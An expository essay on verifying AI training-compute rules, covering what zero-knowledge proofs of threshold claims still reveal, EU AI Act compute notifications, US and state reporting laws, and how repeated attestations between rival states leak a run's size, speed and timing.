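# What a verified statement itself reveals in AI oversight

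## What a perfect proof still tells the verifier

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that convinces one party that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined the idea and gave the first examples, which came from number theory. AI governance researchers have since taken up zero-knowledge proofs and related tools to work out how a company or a state could show that it follows a rule on powerful AI systems without handing those systems to its rivals.

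Zero-knowledge proofs are appealing because few parties will trust a rule that nobody can check, yet the things an inspector would most like to see (the trained model, the data and the code) are also the things most worth stealing. A proof lets the inspector verify a claim without seeing any of them, but the inspector still learns that the claim is true. For example, anyone who accepts a proof that a training run was small learns that it was small, which may be what a competitor or hostile state wanted to know.

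Suppose a developer has trained a large model and wants to show that the training run used less than 10^26 FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips carry out, and the total for a run is the model's training compute. The developer is the prover, the party making a claim about itself, and the verifier is the party checking that claim, perhaps a regulator, an international body or another state. "Below 10^26 FLOP" is a threshold claim, which places a quantity above or below an agreed limit without giving its value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this form, "fewer than X FLOP", to illustrate how a policy goal might become a technical rule.

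The developer first hands over a cryptographic commitment to its training records, which keeps the records hidden but prevents the developer from changing them later. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests hardware that produces such commitments while it computes, so that both sides can later confirm that the developer has supplied the true records. The developer then proves, without revealing the records, that they add up to less than 10^26 FLOP. Zero-knowledge proofs of training already exist in several forms, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts by what each one certifies.

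Verification can fail in many ways. For example, the records might be false, or the developer might run a secret second data center. Baker and colleagues devote much of their paper to those two problems. This section assumes that everything works and the verifier gets a flawless proof of a true claim.

### Zero knowledge as simulation

It is hard to define what it means for a verifier to learn nothing, because the verifier may know a good deal beforehand, and what it says afterwards could come from that. Goldwasser and colleagues instead asked whether the verifier, once told that the claim is true, could have produced by itself everything it saw in the exchange, or something indistinguishable to it. If so, the exchange added nothing. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the technique, states the condition in terms of a simulator, a program that generates the verifier's view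 "from the statement alone".

In one of his worked examples, the prover knows how to color a network of points joined by lines, using three colors, so that no line joins two points of the same color. In each round the prover shuffles the three colors at random, seals the color of each point in its own envelope and hands the envelopes over. The verifier names one line, the prover opens the envelopes for the two points at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colors differ. If the prover has no valid coloring, at least one line joins two points of the same color, so the verifier catches the prover in each round with a probability of at least one over the number of lines. If the network has n points and the parties play n rounds for every line, the chance that such a prover escapes detection is below e^-n. For 100 points that is less than 4 in 10^44.

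What has the verifier seen by the end? Two different random colors per round, and it could have made up that record at home. The simulator guesses which line the verifier will name, seals two different random colors at its ends and rubbish everywhere else, and starts the round again whenever the guess turns out wrong. On average it needs as many attempts as there are lines. The finished record looks like a real one, although no valid coloring went into it. (A cheating prover cannot use the same trick, because it has no way to rewind a real verifier.)

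The method applies to much more than colored networks. Goldwasser and colleagues report a result by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that every claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof, if a common assumption of complexity theory holds. "The records in this envelope add up to less than 10^26 FLOP" is one such claim.

But the simulator starts with a network that does have a valid coloring. Goldwasser and colleagues define zero knowledge only for true statements, and for those the verifier learns essentially nothing except that the statement is true. Anyone who knows that the developer's run stayed below 10^26 FLOP can fabricate the whole exchange, so the exchange reveals nothing beyond that fact, whether the fact is trivial or the developer's most closely guarded secret. The definition doesn't limit what the claim itself reveals. A developer could prove in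 perfect zero knowledge that its run used exactly 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It could also prove that the first bit of its model file is a 1, then that the second is a 0, and so on until the verifier had the whole model.

The guarantee applies only to true statements. A developer whose run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP cannot prove that the run was below the threshold, and the guarantee does not cover what the verifier concludes from the missing proof.

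### Hiding the inputs and hiding the answer

Cryptographers know this gap well from secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. If two colleagues securely compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's pay exactly, even though the protocol worked correctly. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, point out that the standard definitions of security place no constraint on the function that the parties compute. Researchers usually assume that the owners of the data have judged the function acceptable. Baccarini and colleagues add that the means of making that judgment are currently limited.

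*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to mean arranging a flow of information so that each party learns what it should and no more. It calls the two halves of the problem input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy means that others can process your information without seeing it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot use it to infer further facts about the input. In the paper's example of a letter, the envelope provides input privacy, while output privacy requires keeping sensitive things out of the letter itself.

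Zero-knowledge proofs are very good at hiding everything except the statement being proved. They also address what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem, the difficulty of sharing one trustworthy fact without revealing many others. A driver's license shows a bar's doorman the customer's name and address when he needs only their age, but a birth date cut out of the card would be worthless as evidence. A zero-knowledge proof can show only that the customer is old enough. The doorman still learns this fact, but he needs it to do his job and the customer does not mind sharing it.

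A developer may well mind, and it may also have an output privacy problem in the strict sense. A rival that already knows how many chips the developer used, and how fast they are, can turn "below 10^26" into an upper limit on how long those chips were training the model. Such inferences are collateral information, meaning anything a verifier learns from a check beyond the verified statement. Trask and colleagues recommend differential privacy as the main technical tool for protecting outputs. It strictly limits how far anyone can reconstruct a single data point from a result, and they consider it particularly useful for statistics over many people. But a claim about one developer's run covers only a single case, so enough noise to hide whether the run was below the threshold would also make the check useless.

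So the technical tools do not determine which facts should be disclosed. Trask and colleagues separate the ends of an information flow (who should know what) from the means of enforcing it, and confine their paper to the means. Some proposed audit systems leave the question even more open. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and auditors may later request any function of them.

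### What verification designs promise to protect

Designs for checking AI agreements are mostly meant to provide input privacy. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorized access, above all theft. They define a leak as any unauthorized access and count narrow access solely for checking compliance as authorized, so the verdict cannot be a leak under their definition. They do consider the worry that a cleverly designed test might extract more than it should. One of their answers is that the developer can confirm that the test outputs very little, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", which limits how much secret information it can reveal.

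The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a similar promise in the same month. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from the transparency–security trade-off, the fear that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance will make a state less secure. They call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. But they conclude that checks on very large-scale computation look achievable in a form designed to protect all parties' privacy and security. Harack, writing alone a year later, puts the promise most plainly. He says the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, because the other side sees only the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a trusted data center that would re-run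 a declared workload and release only a concise answer to the question at hand.

These authors list weights, data and code as things to protect, but not the result of the check. The omission is understandable, since a check that conveyed nothing would be pointless, but they have spent far more effort on guarding the inputs than on asking what a rival could do with the result. Baker and colleagues come closest when they discuss declarations of who owns large computing clusters. They judge these less sensitive than declarations of what the clusters are doing, which would contain a company's weights and algorithms. They acknowledge that an adversary could use a list of clusters to choose military targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a comparable risk. Their argument addresses the content of a disclosed fact,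 and a verified statement such as "below 10^26 FLOP" needs the same kind of argument.

The bandwidth argument is not a substitute. It holds for weights, because a one-bit output cannot carry a file of many billions of numbers, but one bit is enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### How much one threshold claim conveys

Information theory measures this disclosure in bits. If a rival assigned probability p to an answer before hearing it, the answer conveys log2(1/p) bits. An answer the rival thought as likely as not conveys 1 bit, and one it was already sure of conveys none.

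Suppose the rival thinks the run's compute is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. One of the three factors of ten in that range is below the 10^26 FLOP line, so the rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the run is below it.

| Answer | Probability beforehand | Information | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^26 | 1/3 | log2(3) = 1.58 bits | 10^25 to 10^26, a factor of 10 |
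| Above 10^26 | 2/3 | log2(3/2) = 0.58 bits | 10^26 to 10^28, a factor of 100 |

The two answers convey an average of 0.92 bits, weighted by their probabilities. For comparison, Baccarini and colleagues studied how much information a participant reveals by contributing their salary to a joint average, and found a loss of about 0.7 bits in the arrangement most favorable to the snooper.

The figures depend entirely on what the rival already believed. If it had put the chance of "below" at 1 percent, the same proof would have conveyed 6.6 bits, and if it had already seen the developer's electricity bills, it might have learned almost nothing. A developer rarely knows what its rivals believe, so it cannot be sure how much the proof will tell them.

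Measuring leakage in bits also ignores how useful the information is. Baccarini and colleagues raise this problem with their own measure, which treats the last binary digit of a salary like the first, although a snooper would much rather have the first. Learning whether the developer's exact count of operations was odd or even provides a full bit of information that nobody would want. Learning which side of 10^26 the count fell on provides slightly less than a bit on average, but it could persuade a rival government that it is well ahead or well behind. Baccarini and colleagues mention a family of measures, g-leakage, that add a gain function to represent what an adversary gets out of its guesses. Somebody would still have to define that function for a rival AI developer or a rival state, which takes political judgment more than cryptography.

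So far we have considered a single claim, made once, but in an actual regime at least five other things can reveal information, and the zero-knowledge guarantee covers none of them. The first is where the threshold sits. A threshold of 10^26.5, halfway along the rival's range, would have given the rival a full bit whichever answer came back, while one of 10^24 would have given it nothing. The second is timing, since a proof that arrives in March shows that the run was over by March. Third, the verifier's choice of check can expose the verifier, because asking for a particular test or building hints at what it suspects. Fourth, repeated disclosures add up. Baccarini and colleagues found that a second salary survey with overlapping membership reveals more about a participant in the first, even one who skipped the second. Fifth, refusal can count as an answer, because a verifier may presume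 that a party that will not cooperate has broken the rules, as Baker and colleagues note of nuclear non-proliferation.

### Compliance claims and status claims

Whether a developer has reason to object to the verdict depends on the rule behind it. Suppose an agreement forbids training any model above 10^26 FLOP. "Below" is then a compliance claim, because every party that keeps the agreement can truthfully make it, and a proof only separates compliers from violators. Now suppose a different agreement allows models of any size but requires parties to declare whether each run is above or below that threshold. "Below" is then a status claim, which is true of some compliant parties and false of others, so it reveals something about each party even when all of them comply.

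The same words and proof can convey different information in the two cases. Under the ban, a rival that was already 95 percent sure of the developer's compliance learns 0.07 bits from the proof, and the agreement exists to provide that reassurance. Under the duty to declare, a rival with the beliefs in the table learns either 1.58 or 0.58 bits. Baker and colleagues treat access for checking compliance as authorized. This is well justified for the ban, because a state that joins it has accepted that others will find out whether it keeps its word. The reasoning is weaker for status claims, because a party can keep every rule and still reveal to a rival how large its models are.

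Some rules that look like the first kind behave like the second. If developers above 10^26 FLOP must run a certain safety test, and only they have reason to run it, a proof that the test took place also shows that the developer is above the line. The developer can avoid this by proving the weaker statement that either the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP or the test took place. Every compliant developer, large or small, can prove this. Since a simulator can produce the exchange from the either-or statement alone, the exchange does not reveal which half is true.

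The repair works only where a machine can check both halves, which excludes claims that rest on outside judgment, such as whether a model is dangerous. It also doesn't help a regulator that wants to know which developers are above the threshold so it can send inspectors to them.

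## Reporting a training run above a legal compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, which of their models have passed a compute threshold. Developers submit a figure without using cryptography. The Commission learns more from a truthful filing than just that a model passed the threshold, and some of that extra information could reach the developer's rivals.

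### What an EU notification contains

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the threshold. A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then test it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. "Above 10^25 FLOP" is a status claim, since a developer can obey the law whether its model is above or below the threshold.

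*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects developers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. They can do this because they allocate their chips well in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to file. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, notes that the notification may therefore be due before training is complete and before the model goes on the market.

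The guidelines also ask for the compute figure itself, to two significant figures, and give 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP as an example. This conveys far more than the threshold claim would. The rival in the earlier example, which expected a run of between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, would learn nothing about the amount from "above 10^25". "2.3 × 10^25" conveys 7.3 bits and narrows the range from a factor of 1,000 to about 4 percent. (Some of this precision is illusory if the figure is a forecast.)

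Developers must also describe how they arrived at the figure. The European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act offer two approaches. A hardware-based estimate starts from how many chips run, how fast and for how long, while an architecture-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A description detailed enough for an official to check would reveal either the developer's computing setup or the basic dimensions of its model, though a vague one would reveal little.

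Readers can also infer from the filing that the developer probably plans to sell the model in Europe, although this isn't on the form, because the duty to notify applies to companies that place models on the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to notifying the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trained a large model purely for research could fall outside the rule.

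The notification also reveals that the developer has started a new pre-training run. The Commission treats every version that a developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever name the company sells it under. It concedes that outsiders may need non-public technical details to tell whether a release is a new model in this sense. Someone who could see the notifications would have much of the information needed to tell. A heavily promoted product launched without a new notification would probably be a reworked version of an older model, and competitors spend a lot of time trying to work out whether that is the case.

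A developer can contest the classification, but it has to reveal more to do so. The Commission strongly advises the company to include the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, training techniques and expected context length (how much text it can take in at once), along with actual or forecast benchmark results. The usual argument is awkward because the company has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, while it may be telling its investors something different.

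### From a filing to a date and a cost

Suppose that a rival learns only that a developer has begun a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, where "useful" means the speed it actually achieves in training and not its advertised maximum. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes staff, data and any computing that does not count toward the model, so a bare filing gives a minimum for the developer's spending.

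That minimum depends on the assumptions. A rival that wants a safe lower bound should assume better chips than the developer is likely to have. If each chip performs 10^15 useful FLOP per second at the same hourly price, the cost drops to about $56 million, and a discount on chips would lower it further. The rival can therefore conclude from the filing that the developer is spending at least tens of millions of dollars on one model, which is informative about an obscure company but hardly so about a famous one.

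The EU threshold is ten times lower, and so is the minimum cost it implies. A run of exactly 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours under the original assumptions and costs about $14 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend less than 3 percent of it on such a run. The EU filing also includes the amount of compute used, so a reader can estimate the cost of the actual run as well as the minimum. For 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate is about $32 million.

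The date is often more valuable than the cost. If the rival also knows roughly how many chips the developer has assigned to the run, it can estimate when training will end. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes just under five months on 20,000 chips and about a month on 100,000. The rival can then add some time for testing to forecast the release date, and could bring forward its own launch in response.

The filing gives the Commission much less warning of runs only just above the EU threshold. On 20,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 14 days, which is also the time allowed for filing, so the Commission may not learn of such a run until the day it finishes.

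### Who sees the EU filing

Developers send their notifications through a platform called EU SEND, which ensures that the information stays confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the law to respect this confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the preamble that explains this duty, lists intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets and national security among the interests that officials should protect. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) interpret the Act's documentation rules as following a general principle that more sensitive information should go to a narrower audience.

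The audience is small, but it may include people the developer would rather not inform. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are based, so an American or Chinese company has to report its training compute to a foreign authority. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Together, the notifications form a register of large training runs, some unfinished, at several competing companies, which would be more valuable to a spy than any one company's records of its own plans.

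Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list and does not specify what an entry should contain beyond identifying the model.

An entry on such a list would reveal less than the notification behind it, because the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk on other grounds. A listing therefore shows only that a model passed the threshold or met the other criteria. How well this hides whether the model passed the threshold depends on how many models the Commission designates. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designation. If designations are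 rare, readers will assume that every listed model is above 10^25 FLOP, and they will usually be right.

Absence from the list is harder to interpret. The model might be below the threshold, its developer might have successfully contested the classification, or the Commission might have withheld the entry to protect a trade secret. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so that delay could still cover a product released this year.

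The timing of an entry on the list matters most to a rival. If the Commission listed each model when it was notified, it would reveal unreleased models to the whole industry, sometimes before training had begun. If it waited until release, the entry would add little to what the launch had already made public. The trade secret clause gives the Commission grounds to wait, and the public loses very little if it does, because the protections that depend on a model's classification apply whether or not the model is listed.

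Early evidence from a different procedure suggests that the Commission's dealings with developers may not stay private for long. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the formal requests for information about safety and security that the AI Office sent to developers on 29 August 2026. The Commission did not publicly identify the companies, but by October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies from which Brussels wanted information. Naming them may have been deliberate, and it reveals nothing about their training compute. Still, a developer that wants to hide a model's existence needs its contact with the regulator to stay secret, and here that contact was public within weeks.

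### The American reporting rules

The United States had a comparable rule for about fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing and planned training of models above 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and having them also cover runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect.

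A report of this kind reveals a company's plans. A rival that learns of a finished run can only react to it, but one that learns of a run six months in advance can buy chips, poach staff or start a larger run first. However, American companies would have been reporting to their own government under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that generally bars officials from publishing what a company submits in confidence, unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The arrangement therefore gave companies reasonable protection against competitors while still revealing their plans to the government, as intended.

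The state laws that followed focus on safety practices and reveal less about individual runs. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the California law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with the state by that date.

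| Rule | What the filing identifies | Who learns first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | A model above 10^25 FLOP, with its compute figure | European Commission | Within two weeks of an estimate or total above the line |
| EU list | A model with systemic risk | The public | No date set |
| US federal proposal (2024) | A current or planned run above 10^26 | Commerce Department | Quarterly, up to six months ahead |
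| SB 53 transparency report | A released model above 10^26 FLOP | The public | At release |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Risks from models that the developer uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| RAISE Act registration | A large frontier developer | New York State | By 1 January 2027 |

A rival learns almost nothing from a company's registration in New York. The registration identifies the company but not a training run, and according to The Paypers the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which are already easy to identify. Transparency reports reveal little more. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a report published under it implies that the model exceeded that threshold, but by then the model is already on sale. A developer can also obscure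 which models exceeded the threshold by publishing the same kind of report for its smaller models.

The state can learn of unreleased models through the other channels. SB 53 requires large developers to send one state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such a summary can show that a company is already using a model it has not announced, but the office later publishes only anonymised summaries of what it receives. Incident reports are less predictable, since the state may learn of an unreleased model within days of a reportable incident involving it, at a time the developer did not choose.

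### Whether rivals already know

All this may already be visible. Data centers draw a lot of power, chip makers and their customers publicize large orders, and developers advertise their models. If rivals can work out the size of a run from these, the developer loses nothing by filing.

Power use and chip purchases reveal a lot, but mainly about capacity. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a run on 20,000 chips draws 30 megawatts for nearly five months. The electricity company would certainly notice, and anyone watching the site from above might too. Neither could easily tell whether the chips were training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions. A company known to own 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at the speed assumed earlier, enough for twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP, but it might be doing none.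 Its purchases only limit how much it can train, whereas a filing confirms that a particular run exists and is at least a certain size.

A better argument that a filing reveals little is that the information is already public, but this applies only after the model's release. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, nevertheless estimates the compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rivals would therefore learn almost nothing new from a filing that listed only "above 10^25" for a well-known model already on sale, although an exact figure from the developer would still replace an outsider's estimate.

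The reply fails for unannounced models, which both the EU procedure and the abandoned federal one cover. It is also weak for a small or secretive company whose rivals did not know it could afford a run of this size. A government with good intelligence might already know this, but the developer cannot count on that.

The EU could require less disclosure and still keep the rule. A developer could at first file only the claim that its run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, since the presumption in Article 51 depends only on that. It could supply the figure later if it contests the classification, because the Commission says it will then consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. But without a figure and a method, officials would have less to compare with the company's known hardware and less to help them decide which models to examine first. If nearly every serious developer is above 10^25 FLOP,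 officials could not use the claim alone to choose among them.

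## Repeated compute attestations between rival states

A developer notifies the European Commission about once per model, and the Commission must keep the details confidential. If two rival states agreed to monitor each other's training runs, each would report to the other repeatedly. An attestation is a signed or proven statement about what hardware or a model has done. One attestation may reveal little, but a reader with a series of them can also see what changed from one to the next, and when.

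### Daley's reference agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that would serve as a test case for monitoring. Each side could train models of any size, but it would have to declare in advance any training run above a set threshold of computation on covered chips and allow the run to be monitored. "Above the threshold" is therefore a status claim, and each government would get warning in return for its disclosures. Daley assumes that both governments value warning enough to accept some monitoring.

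National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, jointly governed by the two states, would receive narrowly specified records or reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. It could ask for managed access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Daley does not propose a figure for the threshold. He writes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, so he wants attestation to continue during training.

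Daley thinks a rival could learn how often a laboratory runs its experiments from a sequence of attestations, and how reliable a country's computing base is from patterns in chip availability and outages. The rival could also combine the reports with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements to estimate when a developer's next model is due, or how quickly the state could mobilize its chips. The monitored state also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from the data its rival has stored.

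These inferences are plausible, but Daley doesn't measure any of them. How much a rival could learn depends on what the attestations contain and how often they arrive.

### Proving a run step by step

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove how it trained a model while keeping the model's architecture secret. The developer first publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, on a public ledger. This hash covers the training data, the initial weights, and a private description of the model and training procedure. For the data and weights, the developer uses Merkle roots, hashes built up in layers so that it can later prove one item belongs to a collection without showing the rest.

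The auditor then picks training examples at random. The developer has to run one complete training step on them, which updates the model's weights once, and prove that it did so correctly. This "genesis proof" ties the published hash to actual computation on physical chips.

At every later step, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer of the model and links them to the previous step's roots. Network taps, ideally owned by the auditor, separately hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

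The auditor can challenge any step, during the run or afterwards. It names an intermediate result and a random selection of its entries, and the developer reruns that part and proves in zero knowledge that the entries match the earlier commitments. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 entries would miss all of them with probability 0.99^4605, which is less than 10^-20.

A limit on compute fits into the same proofs. The developer commits to a maximum at the start, and each step proof adds the operations in that step to a running total and checks it against the maximum:

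F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max.

A developer that has reached the limit cannot produce a valid proof for the next step, so each new attestation during the run checks that the limit still holds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Baker and colleagues had reported an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training with existing methods. The new design has a much lower overhead because the chips do the training calculations outside the proof, which checks only samples of the results. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making training exactly reproducible, since repeating a calculation on the same chips can normally give slightly different results.

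Nobody has built this system. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work had started when the paper appeared. It lists thirteen open problems, and the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. No one has produced such a proof for a full language model in the arithmetic the chips use, and the researchers say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

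The first version would also cover only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, as well as reinforcement learning and training across several data centers. According to the paper, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier, so the proof of concept may not cover the runs that governments most want to monitor.

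Secure hardware is another way to verify the same claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a protected area of a chip could attest that total training compute stayed below a threshold. According to the paper, however, current technology is better suited to limited checks on single chips than to full frontier runs.

### What the public record gives away

Even if the system works as planned, anyone can read the ledger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that its metadata would reveal the number of layers in the model and help indicate its approximate scale, but they reply that the regulations their work serves already require developers to disclose both. This defense is weak between rival states, because telling the Commission something in confidence does not reveal it to a foreign intelligence service, as the ledger would.

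The ledger could also reveal the progress of the run, although this is an inference from the design and nobody has tested it. The first commitment and the genesis proof would show that a run was about to begin. Each step adds to the public record, so the rate of new entries would show how fast the run was going. A gap of several hours would suggest a breakdown, and a year of such gaps would give a rival the outage record that Daley worries about. If entries suddenly came twice as fast, the developer might have added chips. When they stopped, the run would probably be finished, although the developer might have abandoned it.

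The running total is more revealing still, because in this design it is public. A rival could subtract one value from the next to find out how many operations each step took. Training a dense model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the total rises by 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step and the rival guesses that each step processes 16 million tokens, it can estimate the size of the model:

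3.9 × 10^19 / (6 × 1.6 × 10^7) = about 400 billion parameters.

The guess about tokens might be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the answer would then be wrong by the same factor. Still, the developer meant to show only that it was under a limit.

The limit can be revealing too. A developer that publicly commits to staying below 3 × 10^26 FLOP has probably told its rivals how large a run it plans.

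The developer could avoid these two disclosures. It could keep the running total inside a commitment and prove only that the total remains below the limit, and it could use a standard limit that applies to everyone, so that the limit doesn't reflect its own plans. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a protocol for verifying the answers that AI companies sell through their online services, similarly limits what it reveals. It lists everything the protocol may leak, and it deliberately leaves out any overall count of requests and any sequence numbers that customers could see.

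### Repeated thresholds and crossing times

Suppose the total stays hidden and the rival receives only yes-or-no answers about thresholds. The rival in the earlier examples expected a run of between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and one answer gives it at most one bit on average. But if it can choose each threshold after hearing the previous answer, it can halve the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale) every time. The table shows this for a run whose true total is 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

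| Threshold (FLOP) | Answer | Range that remains (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 × 10^26 | Below | 10^25 to 3.16 × 10^26 | 31.6 |
| 5.62 × 10^25 | Above | 5.62 × 10^25 to 3.16 × 10^26 | 5.62 |
| 1.33 × 10^26 | Above | 1.33 × 10^26 to 3.16 × 10^26 | 2.37 |
| 2.05 × 10^26 | Above | 2.05 × 10^26 to 3.16 × 10^26 | 1.54 |
| 2.55 × 10^26 | Below | 2.05 × 10^26 to 2.55 × 10^26 | 1.24 |

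Five answers narrow the range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 1.24. Ten would narrow it to less than 1 percent, more precise than the figure developers file with the Commission.

These answers can reveal more over time even when the proofs behind them are perfect. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a system that checks at intervals whether a person wrote a text. Its proofs reveal nothing beyond the decision to accept or reject, but each decision still reveals a bit of information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar buildup when AI systems debate a question before a judge. Under its assumptions, disclosure grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds until there is little left to reveal, even if the debate continues to produce accurate answers.

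The states could make this harder by fixing the thresholds in advance. Five evenly spaced thresholds divide the range into six bands, so a rival would know a run's total compute only to within a factor of 3.2. But compute accumulates during training, so if the attestations continue throughout, the rival also learns when the run passes each threshold below its final total.

Suppose that a run passes 10^25 FLOP and then 10^26 FLOP 30 days later. It has carried out 9 × 10^25 operations in 2.59 million seconds, an average of 3.5 × 10^19 per second. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run is using

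3.5 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^14) = about 87,000 chips.

If its speed is constant, the run started about three days before it passed the first threshold and would need another 300 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. So two dates are enough for the rival to estimate the run's speed, starting date and future progress. The number of chips is less certain, since only 35,000 chips could do the same work if each performed 10^15 useful FLOP per second. A government interested in how quickly its rival can train a model may care more about the speed.

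Late reporting only partly hides the time between crossings. Suppose the developer can report each crossing up to a week late, and its two reports arrive 30 days apart. The real gap could be as short as 23 days, if only the second report was a week late, or as long as 37 days, if only the first was.

| Longest delay in reporting | Real gap if reports are 30 days apart | Chips that the rival infers |
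|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 87,000 |
| 7 days | 23–37 days | 70,000–113,000 |
| 14 days | 16–44 days | 59,000–163,000 |
| 30 days | 0–60 days | At least 43,000 |

Weekly reporting therefore leaves the rival with a fairly good estimate. On a strict weekly calendar, the reports would arrive 28 or 35 days apart, with ranges about as wide. A delay of up to 30 days removes the upper limit, but the run in the example reaches 10^26 FLOP in only 33 days. If that is the threshold for concern, the rival might not learn that the run has passed it until a month later.

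A rival may already know that a cluster of this size exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cautions that this figure comes from a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. The speed assumed above is roughly what an H100 achieves in training, so the cluster in the example would be almost nine times the size of a 10,000-chip facility.

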